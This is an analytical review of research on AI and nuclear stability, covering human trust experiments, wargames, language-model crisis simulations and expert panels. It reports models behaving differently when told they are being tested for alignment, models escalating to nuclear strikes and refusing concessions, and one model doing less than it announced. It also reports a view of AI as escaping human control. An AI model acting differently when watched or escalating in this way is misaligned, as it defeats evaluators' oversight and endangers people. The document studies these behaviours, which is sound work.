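Reliance on AI rose and then fell with experience. Horowitz and Kahn scored participants on their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. After advice from an AI, people with the lowest scores changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with more background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know nothing about AI tend to distrust it, people who know a little trust it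 too much, and people who know a lot are more balanced.

A lower rate of switching could mean better judgement or just stubbornness. The best evidence for better judgement comes from participants who did badly during practice. Among those of them with little AI background, about half of the changes made on an AI's advice corrected a mistake and half introduced one. Among those with the most background, nearly 70 per cent of the changes corrected a mistake.

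Horowitz and Kahn randomised the advice people received, but could not randomise how much they already knew about AI. They adjusted for differences such as age and education, but people who know a lot about AI may also differ in other ways, so training officers in AI might not produce the same improvement. The participants were also poor at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, when guessing would give 2.5, so taking advice was often sensible. A trained warning officer would have more reason to trust her own judgement.

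The findings only partly match Horowitz's later model of overconfidence, distrust and calibration. The survey supports the idea that a little knowledge makes people overconfident, but it found distrust among those with the least experience. Because it compared different people at one time, it can't show how a crew's trust in one system would change over the years.

How the adviser was described also mattered. People followed the human analyst more often than the AI when the adviser was described as extensively tested, but followed the AI more often when it was described as still in testing. A nuclear command would probably tell its officers that a warning program had passed every test, and the experiment suggests that being told this would alone make them more likely to accept the program's mistakes.

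Identifying an aircraft is a very different task from judging a nuclear warning. *AI-nuclear integration*, a summary of an undergraduate thesis, describes an experiment closer to the second task. Participants faced a crisis like Petrov's, with an AI decision-support system to advise them. The summary presents the results as evidence that automation bias could be destabilising even when a human has the final say.

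### A secret way to disable the enemy's missiles

A technology that threatens nuclear forces could cause a war by making its owner too confident or its target afraid. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, compared these dangers in a wargame about cyberattacks on nuclear command systems (NC3). Over about two years, 580 people in 115 teams played the same game. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of Our State, which was in dispute with Other State over a territory called the Gray Region. Both countries had nuclear weapons and comparable armed forces.

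Most teams planned for two crises, an uprising and an invasion, in about three hours. In the uprising, Other State stirs up a revolt in the Gray Region, declares that it now rules the region, and threatens to defend it with nuclear weapons if necessary. In the invasion, Other State attacks Our State, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first. Teams wrote a plan for each crisis and chose from sixteen kinds of action.

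Schneider and colleagues randomly gave each team an exploit, a vulnerability, both or neither. An exploit was a means of breaking into Other State's NC3 that would probably stop Other State from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. A vulnerability meant that Other State could do the same to the team. The two had nearly identical descriptions, including the same doubts about how long the effect would last.

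| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert in the uprising | Used nuclear weapons in the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | None |
| Neither | 28% | None |

No team used nuclear weapons in the uprising. In the invasion, almost 90 per cent of the teams with an exploit put their nuclear forces on alert, and the teams with only a vulnerability were the least likely to do so.

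The result for nuclear use is stronger than the result for alerts in the uprising. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had nearly 30 teams, and around nine teams in total used nuclear weapons. Half of the teams had the exploit, so if it made no difference, the chance that all nine would come from that half is roughly (1/2)⁹, or one in 512. The gap in alerts during the uprising is about 23 teams against 16, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six.

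Many teams treated the exploit as an opening for a wider attack. Forty-three teams described a counterforce campaign in their plans for the invasion, and all but four of these included a cyberattack on Other State's NC3. Nineteen combined the cyberattack with other kinds, such as air strikes. Players often gave the exploit's secrecy as a reason to use it, because they thought a covert attack was less likely to cause escalation. They were also more confident in the exploit than its description justified. In the invasion, just over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans anyway.

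Teams with only a vulnerability were more cautious. In the uprising, 60 per cent of their players reported that the vulnerability made them more reluctant to use nuclear weapons, as did 48 per cent in the invasion. Some doubted that their own weapons would work. But some vulnerable teams tried to protect their ability to retaliate by automating it or by letting junior commanders launch. One team planned to have its commanders retaliate with nuclear weapons if Other State successfully attacked its NC3, even without a nuclear attack, and to warn Other State of this plan. Schwartz and Horowitz later tested how the targets of this kind of threat respond.

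The game therefore suggests that the owner's confidence is more dangerous than the target's fear, at least at the start of a crisis. The game could not test how fear builds between two states, because teams had no live opponent and their plans for the uprising did not affect the invasion. In Schelling's account, fear grows when each side sees the other react. A team that chose restraint when it first learned of its vulnerability might have changed its mind after seeing its rival's response.

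### From cyber weapons to AI

Like the exploit, AI software for finding mobile launchers would threaten a rival's ability to retaliate, and its owner could not be sure how well or for how long it would work. If players overrated an exploit despite clear warnings about its limits, leaders might also overrate tracking software after an impressive demonstration. AI could also help a state discover a real exploit, since it is good at finding flaws in computer code.

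But an exploit can disable missiles without destroying anything, whereas tracking software is useful for a first strike only if someone then bombs the launchers. Leaders could not see such an attack as covert or mild, so they might be more hesitant than the players were. The rival could also still fire until the bombs landed. The game also had no equivalent of a decision-support system. Players read briefing papers and debated with each other, so the results cannot show what happens when software selects the information or recommends a plan.

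Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the exploit very powerful. They think a real exploit could be that powerful only against a highly centralised command system with few backups. Kollars and Schechter (2021), in *Pathologies of obfuscation*, argue that cyber wargames have weaker scenarios and data because knowledge about cyber weapons is so divided among specialists. Designers of AI wargames face the same problem, since few people know both AI and nuclear forces well.

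### Wargames about AI itself

*Algorithmic Stability*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, reports on games played in early 2023 by 29 people with at least ten years of experience in national security. They represented Green State, whose nuclear-armed rival, Purple State, was threatening one of its allies. One group received intelligence about how far the rival had adopted AI, while the other group did not know this. The rival's moves were fixed in advance and became steadily more aggressive, ending with conventional strikes on targets that included Green State's early-warning radars.

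The two groups responded similarly to the opening crisis, mixing diplomacy and economic pressure with military moves. CSIS concludes that this contradicts the view that AI is inherently escalatory, but the experiment is too weak to support that conclusion. With 14 or 15 players in each group, the share choosing a given action would have had to differ between groups by about 36 percentage points to rule out chance. The experiment also varied only what players knew about the rival's AI. To test whether AI itself leads to escalation, CSIS would have needed a group whose rival had no AI.

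The players' discussions are more informative than the comparison. Both groups wanted more surveillance of the rival, but some players worried that the rival's automated warning systems would mistake the extra aircraft and sensors for preparations to attack. Players who did not know the extent of the rival's AI sought more diplomatic contact. CSIS reports that gaps in intelligence about a rival's algorithms made escalation more likely once fighting had begun. At that stage, players had to choose which parts of the rival's military network to attack, and CSIS warns that blinding a rival could trigger an automated retaliation system.

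More recent exercises deal directly with AI in nuclear command, but they are mostly structured discussions. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability*, published in April 2025, participants imagined four futures, including an AI arms race and a world in which humans kept control. They considered how AI would affect attack warning, targeting and decision support in each. Such an exercise can produce hypotheses and policy ideas, but it cannot measure the effect of AI because it does not run the same crisis with and without it.

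In autumn 2025 the Hoover Institution, where Schneider directs a wargaming programme, ran a game in which an AI-enabled defensive system causes a crisis over Taiwan to escalate out of control. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, Keating (2026) describes playing a senior Chinese military leader, with American political staff and China specialists as fellow players. The AI's failure was scripted, so the game could show how these players might respond to such a failure but not how likely one is.

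Rautenbach wants governments and funders to pay for experimental wargames on AI decision support, because much of what analysts believe about it still rests on theory and historical analogy. In one useful design, several dozen teams would receive the same ambiguous missile warning. Some would have an AI adviser that was usually right, some would have one that was often wrong, and some would have only human advisers. If each team also faced a live opponent, researchers could see whether the AI made both sides calmer or more afraid.

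### How far the results apply to a real crisis

External validity is how far a result holds outside the study, for example for real leaders in a real crisis. Experiments are better at showing what a change does within a scenario than how often something will happen in the world. In the invasion, 21 per cent of the teams with only an exploit used nuclear weapons, but the designers had written that crisis to push teams to the brink. To turn this figure into a real risk, an analyst would also need to know how often such crises happen and how often a state in one would have an exploit that it trusted, and the wargame provides no evidence on either. If there were a 5 per cent chance of such a crisis in a decade and a 10 per cent chance that the state had the exploit, the risk would be about one in 1,000 per decade. If both chances were 50 per cent, it would be about one in 20.

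The players also differ from the people who would make the decision. In the game run by Schneider and colleagues, 71 per cent were American and only about 16 per cent had expertise in nuclear weapons, though more than half had at least fifteen years of professional experience. Schwartz and Horowitz partly answered this objection by recruiting MPs. They also cite a review of 162 pairs of experiments in which political elites generally responded to changes in a scenario much as the public did. But other studies have found large gaps between elites and the public in basic support for using nuclear weapons. An experiment on the public may therefore be a better guide to the effect of automation than to how many leaders would back down. Even its value as a guide to automation's effect is uncertain, since automation made the threat more credible to the public but not to the MPs.

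Because nobody dies if a player makes a mistake, players could be more reckless, or more cautious if they want to look responsible in front of colleagues. Wargames reduce this problem somewhat by holding people's attention. When Schneider and colleagues tested understanding of the scenario, 97.5 per cent of players in an online version answered correctly, compared with 73 per cent of people who read the same material in a survey. Schelling found that players could become so absorbed that a game began to seem real. But even an absorbing game cannot reproduce the fear of a president who believes that missiles may land within minutes.

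Running a game many times reduces the effect of chance, such as one unusually aggressive player, but it does not correct an error that every run shares. If low stakes made all 115 teams bolder than a real cabinet, another thousand teams would only give a more precise estimate of how bold people are in wargames. Comparisons between groups are more reliable, if low stakes affect every group about equally.

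Schneider and colleagues list players of more than thirty nationalities, but none are Russian or Chinese. Indian and Pakistani experts did play the Thailand uprising scenario. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed Russians and Chinese, but about identifying aircraft, which is a much less sensitive subject than nuclear launch. British participants were the right choice for Schwartz and Horowitz, who studied how British people respond to a Russian threat. But their results cannot show whether Russian leaders would want to make that threat, or how they would respond to an automated threat from the West.

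Researchers often use stand-ins for the rival, such as the Americans who played Chinese military leaders in the Hoover game. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a newer approach, in which an ordinary commercial AI system played Russia against human players from NATO countries. The game's designers gave the AI a model of Russian priorities, institutions and limits on escalation. An American playing a Russian general and an AI following a Western model of Russia could both make the same mistake if Western analysts misunderstand how Moscow thinks about deterrence, as Kofman and Fink argue some have.

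## Simulated nuclear crises played by language models

An AI system can play one side of a simulated crisis, such as Russia, against human opponents, or it can play both sides. Researchers have put large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, in charge of imaginary states to see whether the models start wars.

### How a simulation runs

A researcher writes a prompt that gives a model the state it leads, that state's goals, the events so far and the actions available. The model replies with a choice and usually its reasons. Ordinary software then works out the consequences, adds the rival's move to the history and sends each side a new prompt. This repeats until one side wins or the turns run out.

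A model can draw only on its training and the prompt, so the researcher controls how much information it has about earlier events in the crisis. Models also generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to a truce in one run and a missile launch in another. A single run is therefore little evidence of how a model usually behaves.

### The first studies

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, simulated eight nations over 14 turns, with the same model running all eight. Each nation chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear attack. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and an early version of GPT-4; Anthropic's Claude 2; and Meta's Llama 2. Each model played the simulation ten times from each of three starting points: peace, an invasion and a cyberattack.

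Rivera and colleagues scored every action, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike. No model's average score fell significantly during the simulation, and in some runs it rose by more than half in a single turn. Nuclear attacks made up 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched one. They made up about 7 per cent of the actions of an early version of GPT-4, which gave "We have it! Let's use it" as its reason for one of them. This version had not had the extra training that teaches models to follow instructions and avoid harm.

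These results could not show whether people would have behaved differently. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national-security experts, in 48 teams, with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o in a simulated crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The models played separately from the experts, and a single model wrote the whole discussion of each imaginary team. The game had two moves and 21 possible actions, none of them nuclear.

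GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models resembled the experts less. All three were more likely than the experts to give orders to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let a new AI weapon pick targets. The simulated players rarely disagreed. When Lamparth and colleagues described every player as a strict pacifist, or every player as an aggressive sociopath, the choices did not change significantly.

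### Payne's tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, tested newer models in longer nuclear crises. He used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two imaginary states loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

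On every turn, each model assessed the situation and forecast its rival's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from a ladder of 30 options, which Payne scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the options but not the scores.

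The models' forecasts of their rivals' moves were off by an average of 85 points for Claude, 97 for GPT-5.2 and 149 for Gemini. GPT-5.2 tended to predict milder moves than its rivals made, while Gemini predicted harsher ones. A useful baseline would be a rule that always predicts a repeat of the rival's last move, since a model has to beat that rule to show any skill at predicting its opponent.

Some of the worst forecasts came at the most dangerous moments. In one game, GPT-5.2 had repeatedly done less than it announced, and Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would keep to conventional war, but GPT-5.2 then launched a nuclear campaign.

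At least one side reached the level of a limited nuclear strike in 95 per cent of the games, and the level of threatening the other's cities in 76 per cent. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder, even when it was losing. Rivals stepped back after only about a quarter of nuclear moves, which included threats as well as strikes.

### What the 95 per cent means

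Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of games. This may be slightly too high, because Payne's threshold was 450 points, the score for a limited strike, and a threat against cities scores 850 even if nobody fires. Claude described one such threat as "staying below actual nuclear use". Payne mentions three occasions when a state made such a threat before either side had used a nuclear weapon. Even if three games were not counted as nuclear use, the share would be 17 of 21, or 81 per cent.

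The figure is also a share of games rather than decisions. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that even the most aggressive model chose moves at or above the level of a limited strike in at most 11 per cent of its decisions. The two figures are compatible because an average game had about 31 decisions. If each had an independent 10 per cent chance of reaching that level, about 96 per cent of games would reach it at least once. The share of games is the better measure of danger, since one nuclear strike is already a disaster, but the share of decisions better indicates what a model would recommend when asked once.

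The critique's main objection is to the simulated accidents. When a state chose a nuclear move, including a threat, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the software would replace it with a move one to three steps higher, never lower. Accidents caused two of the three all-out wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen a limited nuclear campaign in one and a final warning in the other. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. Payne reports this, but his totals still count the two accidents as GPT-5.2 reaching strategic war.

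The scoring rewarded aggression too. The side that chose the more aggressive move gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game. Nuclear combat wore down both sides' forces, but the rules did not penalize civilian deaths. Payne suggests that training or a fear of looking weak may explain why the models refused to make concessions. They may also have been responding to the scoring, since restraint lost territory.

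### Deadlines

GPT-5.2 escalated more often and won more games when there was a deadline. In open-ended games it reached the level of a limited nuclear strike 17 per cent of the time, and it lost all four of its games against the other models. With a deadline it reached that level every time and won six of eight games. Claude won all six of its open-ended games but only two of six with a deadline. Payne concludes that a model that looks safe in one setting may be dangerous in another.

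That warning is sound, but the games cannot show that the deadline made the difference, because the scenarios also differed. The open-ended games were about alliances and rising powers. The games with deadlines included a plot to overthrow the government and an imminent nuclear attack, where the models were told that "success requires decisive nuclear action". Payne acknowledges the problem in a footnote and replies that each model behaved consistently across several scenarios. A better test would run the same scenario many times with and without the deadline.

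### The same model, asked differently

Two later studies also tested GPT-5.2. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 expert-written scenarios. Varying the countries and wording produced 9,514 prompts, and each model answered every prompt five times. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a state in the last round of a game. Only that state had nuclear weapons, and launching them guaranteed victory.

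| Study | GPT-5.2's task | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a state through a long crisis | 17% of games, counting some threats |
| Payne, with deadline | Lead a state that must win by a set turn | Every game, counting some threats |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses to a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Touchent | Advise a state that can launch without retaliation | 93–100% of runs |

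A single percentage for how often GPT-5.2 "uses nuclear weapons" would therefore mean little. Some of the variation is sensible, since good advice depends on the situation. But models also react to details that should not matter. Touchent found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs when it was already winning. Telling it to do all its reasoning in English raised the rate to 93 per cent, while telling it to reason in Japanese instead resulted in a rate of 37 per cent.

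Language models can give different answers to the same question. In the escalation scenarios of Jensen and colleagues, the five answers to each prompt all agreed in only 43 per cent of cases, and for 24 per cent of prompts a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. The models rarely recommended using nuclear weapons, but they recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent of answers. The models chose a nuclear threat or strike about three times as often when advising North Korea as when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because the two countries have different nuclear policies.

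A fixed set of answers can also exclude the response a model would otherwise give. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation and 14 of 24 about arms control. In all 14 of those arms-control answers, the models proposed conditional cooperation, which was not one of the original options.

Researchers can reduce these problems by shuffling the options, varying the wording and repeating each question. People are also sensitive to wording, so researchers need human answers to the same questions to tell whether the models are less consistent than experts. The inconsistency still matters to a government considering such a model, because two officials could ask about the same crisis and receive opposite advice.

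### Advisers, leaders and rivals

People use these simulations to support claims about how a model would advise a government, how human leaders would behave, and how a rival would react to a state that takes advice from AI, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

The studies come closest to showing how a model would advise a government. Jensen and colleagues and Touchent asked models for advice, while Rivera and colleagues and Payne had models make the decisions, which few people propose. To predict the advice in a real crisis, researchers would need to test the system that officials use, including its instructions, documents and tools. They would also need to know what officials do with the advice, which these simulations did not test because none included a human decision-maker. A president might ignore a reckless recommendation, or might never see a cautious option because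 the model left it out.

A model can stand in for human leaders only if it makes similar choices and changes them for similar reasons. Of the studies discussed here, only the one by Lamparth and colleagues compared models directly with people, and those people were experts standing in for a president's advisers. Matching the average human choice would not be enough, because a crisis can depend on one unusual leader. A model that plays pacifists and sociopaths the same way cannot show what difference the leader makes. Payne's models never made a concession, whereas Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba in 1962. Payne agrees that researchers must calibrate models against human behaviour before relying on them, and sees his tournament as a step towards that.

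These simulations provide almost no evidence about how a rival would react to AI advice. Rivera and colleagues told their models that AI also controlled the other nations, but they never varied this, so its effect is unknown. Payne's models judged each other as national leaders. Researchers could give human players the same crisis and tell only half of them that the enemy's leaders rely on AI. Officials from the rival state would be the best players, since the question is how they would react.

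### Borrowed strategy and missing fear

Models learn from text that includes Cold War strategy and novels about nuclear war, so they may be repeating what they have read. Rivera and colleagues suggest that scholars write more about how wars escalate than about how they are avoided, which could push models towards escalation, though they did not test this. Other texts could have the opposite effect. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about Hiroshima and its survivors may explain why some models are more restrained when they reason in Japanese.

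Payne replies that a familiar setting lets models use relevant knowledge, and that his three models behaved very differently in the same Cold War setting. The setting therefore did not determine the outcome, but the models could still be imitating different parts of their training. Some of the behaviour also came from the prompts. Gemini often described its unpredictability as a weapon, but Payne had told the models that one of the two leaders was unpredictable. His best answer is that each model played both leaders and kept its own style in both roles.

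Models also have nothing to lose. Payne thinks fear helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, and that models may lack it. Players in human wargames are safe too, but they can imagine their own families under attack. This difference is a serious objection to using models as stand-ins for leaders. It matters much less for predicting what a model would advise, because a model advising a real president would have nothing to lose either.

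### When the model knows it is a test

A model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war. He varied the chance of success, public support, civilian and military deaths, and economic cost. In half of the trials, he added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values."

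That sentence lowered average willingness from about 21 to 7, and every model became less willing. The chance of success appeared to have the most influence on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian deaths appeared to have the most influence on 12 of them when it was included. This shift happened mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support, not because they all gave more weight to civilian deaths.

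Models in the crisis simulations may have acted more peacefully than they would in use if they suspected a safety test, or more aggressively if they thought they were playing a game. Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes. Rivera and colleagues instead told the models that their actions would have real consequences, though a model might not believe it. Chupilkin's question was about war in general, and his sentence was unusually blunt, so the size of the effect in a nuclear crisis is unknown. Researchers could measure it by running each crisis with and without such a sentence.

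### Thousands of crises

Results also become outdated when a company replaces a model. Rivera and colleagues found GPT-3.5 among the most escalatory models and its successor, GPT-4, among the least. By September 2026, Chupilkin was testing GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, both newer than the models Payne had used in a study published that February. Researchers can reuse the same scenarios with each new model to see what has changed.

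The best argument for these simulations is that they are easy to repeat. Schneider and colleagues needed about two years to run their wargame with 115 human teams. If something happens in one crisis in a hundred, it has a 31 per cent chance of never appearing in 115 games, while 10,000 simulated games would produce about 100 examples. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that governments could use large numbers of simulated games to try out more ways of deterring an enemy and avoiding inadvertent escalation, which results from a deliberate act whose effect on the rival nobody foresaw.

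Playing 10,000 games with one model is more like questioning one strange person 10,000 times than questioning 10,000 leaders. Researchers can get around this by using models to find dangerous scenarios and people to check them. They might simulate a crisis thousands of times, varying the warning time, the state of the hotline and the number of surviving missiles, and look for small changes that often turn a truce into a war. They could then test the few most worrying cases on human teams. This would find only dangers that models and people share, and would miss any that come from human fear, exhaustion or pride.

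## Expert panels, scenarios and probability estimates

Most assessments of AI and nuclear stability depend on people's judgements about which crises could really happen, even when researchers can simulate thousands of them. *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a study by the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, concluded that experts' views are often the only evidence about parts of the risk.

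### Asking experts

Expert elicitation is a structured way to get judgements or probabilities from specialists. It can combine knowledge that no single person has, and it can show which disputed fact makes two specialists disagree. It cannot replace data on nuclear exchanges, because no specialist has observed one.

In an open discussion, a forceful speaker can sway the group without knowing more than anyone else. In the Delphi method, experts answer separately, read an anonymous summary of the group's answers and revise their own. Another method, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, begins with "seed questions" whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. Experts who do well on these get more weight in the final result. The National Academies report that in most studies this method gave better-calibrated results than weighting everyone equally, and that it often gave some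 experts no weight.

Good seed questions about AI and nuclear weapons are hard to find. Organisers could ask how often a program mistook decoys for launchers in an exercise whose results they knew. But an expert who answered well might still be a poor judge of what a president would do.

Specialists also tend to be overconfident. In one experiment, people gave ranges that they were 98 per cent sure contained the right answer. The answer fell outside the range 41 per cent of the time, and 23 per cent of the time after feedback. Splitting a question into parts can also raise estimates. People estimated about 70 per cent more deaths from unnatural causes when they estimated accidents, homicides and other causes separately and added them up. A panel that rates the danger of AI in warning, planning and communications one by one may therefore reach a higher total than a panel with the same beliefs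 that answers a single question.

### RAND's workshops of 2017

Geist and Lohn based their 2018 study on three workshops that brought nuclear specialists together with people who worked on AI.

| Date and place | Participants | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May, Santa Monica | 16, many of them RAND researchers in nuclear or AI-related fields | Find uses of AI that might attract nuclear states in four imagined futures |
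| 25 May, San Francisco | 19: seven from AI, five from national security, three from both and four from neither | Debate launcher tracking, AI advice to leaders and the lessons of arms control |
| 9 June, Arlington | 15: eight nuclear specialists, five AI specialists (mostly in policy) and two experts on military procurement | Suggest how governments should respond |

The first workshop started from the premise that world politics would be easier to predict than AI. In one scenario, the New START treaty collapsed and Russia gained a significant lead in strategic nuclear weapons by the early 2030s. In another, China built up its arsenal until it matched those of the United States and Russia. In the third, Pakistan used small nuclear weapons to make an invading Indian force withdraw. In the last, a collapsing North Korean regime attacked South Korea, Japan and China. Participants filled in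 the details of each side's forces and looked for places where AI might be useful.

New START has since expired and China's arsenal has grown quickly, but Russia has not gained the imagined lead and China is still far from parity. This does not make the scenarios failed forecasts, because they were prompts for discussion. Each detail added to a scenario makes it less likely. The treaty's collapse followed by a Russian lead, for example, cannot be more probable than the treaty's collapse alone. But a detailed story tends to seem more likely than a vague one, so readers can easily mistake such scenarios for forecasts.

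Scenario writers can also leave out dates. BASIC (2024), a London research organisation, did so in a study of how new technologies might affect arms control, because timelines change so often. It listed signs that each technology was advancing quickly, then checked its analysis with specialists from outside nuclear policy.

### Complacents, Alarmists and Subversionists

Geist and Lohn sorted the views they heard into three camps. Complacents thought AI was unlikely to manage the tasks that would upset the nuclear balance. To track launchers, it would need data that nobody could collect and would have to see through decoys. They considered judging whether a crisis was about to escalate such a broad problem that a machine that did it better than people would probably be better than people at everything.

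Alarmists expected AI to expose nuclear forces or otherwise disturb the balance, and some would not trust an algorithm with any part of a nuclear decision. A few participants had seen earlier attempts to build such algorithms and remembered them as inept efforts that left out the emotional and ethical sides of a decision.

Subversionists were mainly concerned with how an enemy could trick AI. Trickery could help stability if states learned to hide their launchers from tracking software, but it could harm stability if an attacker became convinced that it could fool the other side's warning system.

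The camps summarize the arguments well, but they are a poor measure of how many experts hold each view. Geist and Lohn don't say how many participants belonged to each camp, and the three workshops had at most 50 participants in total. Geist and Lohn also suspected that they had heard too little from Complacents, because the AI engineers who attended were probably more interested in safety than most of their colleagues.

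Geist and Lohn report that participants overall agreed that AI had significant potential to upset nuclear stability by 2040. That is hard to reconcile with the Complacents' view unless "potential" covers outcomes they considered unlikely. One participant might have meant a 5 per cent chance and another 60 per cent. The organisers could have found out whether participants really agreed by asking them for probabilities.

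### Why they disagreed about launchers

The groups at the second workshop disagreed about whether AI could track a rival's launchers or whether deception would defeat it. The people who knew most about nuclear weapons had more confidence in AI than the group that included an AI expert who specialized in machine-made fakes.

A likely explanation is that each group had different failures in mind. Nuclear specialists would have known how much intelligence agencies had learned from the routines of Soviet missile crews, and could see what faster analysis might add. The AI expert knew how easily that analysis could go wrong. By 2017 researchers had shown that altering an image in ways too small for a person to see could make a program give whatever answer an attacker chose.

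Those demonstrations do not settle the dispute, because a launcher crew cannot edit the pixels in an enemy's satellite photograph. The crew has to change the scene being photographed, with paint, nets or decoys, and the same trick may also have to fool radar and radio intercepts. But the attacker cannot be sure that it has found every trick. The dispute is about whether deception that works on one program in a laboratory would also work on several kinds of sensor in the field.

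The third workshop discussed the question but reached no consensus, possibly because most participants did not know the technical details. They suggested attacking the sensors and communications that tracking software depends on, which would work even if nobody could fool the software.

The National Academies recommend asking experts only about the parts of a problem that they know from experience. To assess whether AI can track missile launchers, for example, satellite specialists could estimate how often a sensor would see each vehicle, AI researchers how often software would confuse a launcher with a decoy, and missile officers how quickly crews would change their habits. An analyst could then combine the separate answers, whereas a single vote on the whole question would mix the three judgements.

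Participants also split over whether leaders should take advice from AI. Some wanted people to keep strict control of these decisions, and others called that unrealistic. Geist and Lohn had the impression that younger participants were more comfortable with leaders taking such advice. If so, opinion could shift as younger officials replace older ones, even without new evidence.

### Has agreement grown?

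Two later exercises asked similar questions. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, interviewed 32 senior experts on nuclear security and technology for *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*. In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) held a one-day roundtable for more than 60 people from government, industry, universities, think tanks and charitable funders. Neither group reached a consensus. NTI describes its report as a range of responses, and the roundtable ended without an agreed view on whether AI makes nuclear weapons safer or more dangerous.

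Interviews let people speak without an audience, and the experts NTI interviewed raised dangers that the RAND workshops had not emphasised. Several worried less about machines launching missiles than about attackers using AI to deceive or harass the people in charge of the missiles. One feared that a president might read a polished briefing written by a language model and assume that officials had already checked it carefully. Researchers could test this hypothesis by giving officials the same briefing with and without a label saying that a machine wrote it.

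NTI asked first which risks new technologies create and then which opportunities they offer, so its report was almost certain to find both. The contributors included members of NTI's own board and science advisory group, some of whom took part in several rounds of interviews.

The roundtable had other weaknesses. Participants received two background papers beforehand, which may have steered the discussion. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on powerful AI, helped organise and fund the event, and another sponsor might have invited different people. The report also often uses the phrase "participants noted", which could mean a few people or most of them.

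Experts with quite different politics now say much the same about human control of nuclear decisions. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) includes meaningful human control of these decisions among its five principles. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Peters (2026) argues that the dangers of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits. But few of the experts at RAND in 2017 seem to have wanted machines to launch missiles either, so this suggests lasting agreement more than growing agreement.

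Experts still disagree about AI advisers. NTI's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 paper by Jill Hruby and Nina Miller, called AI decision support relatively low in risk and likely to be stabilising. Participants in the 2026 roundtable thought it could pose extreme risks. Peters wants the Pentagon to use language models to study how crises escalate. Some of this disagreement may come from the term "decision support", which can mean software that finds a document or software that tells a president what to do.

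Disagreement about AI itself may have widened. FAS's *Converging Risks* (2026), which draws on workshops with over 300 people, describes three views of AI: that it is largely a mirage that will disappoint investors, that it is a powerful but normal technology like electricity, and that it may become an autonomous power that escapes human control. Geist and Lohn had set superintelligence aside as barely relevant to nuclear strategy, but *Converging Risks* treats the third view as one of its two main perspectives.

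These exercises don't measure a trend, because the organisers asked different people different questions. Finding out whether agreement is growing would require asking the same panel the same precise questions every year or two.

### From a false alarm to a launch

Engineers often assess the risk of a rare disaster, such as a reactor meltdown, by breaking it into steps and estimating the probability of each. They may use an event tree, which traces what could follow from an initial failure, or a fault tree, which traces the disaster back to its possible causes.

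*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses a fault tree to study how a false alarm could lead the United States or Russia to launch. It describes the American procedure as a series of conferences. When one kind of sensor reports a possible attack, operators look for an innocent explanation. If a second kind of sensor seems to confirm the report, a further conference assesses the threat. If commanders then have high confidence that the attack is real, they brief the president, who decides whether to launch.

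An event tree for this procedure can be very simple. All the numbers here are invented.

- Sensors raise ten false alarms a year.
- A second kind of sensor seems to confirm one in 20 of them.
- Commanders express high confidence in one in 50 of those.
- The president launches in response to one in 100 of those.

The yearly risk is 10 × 1/20 × 1/50 × 1/100, or one in 10,000.

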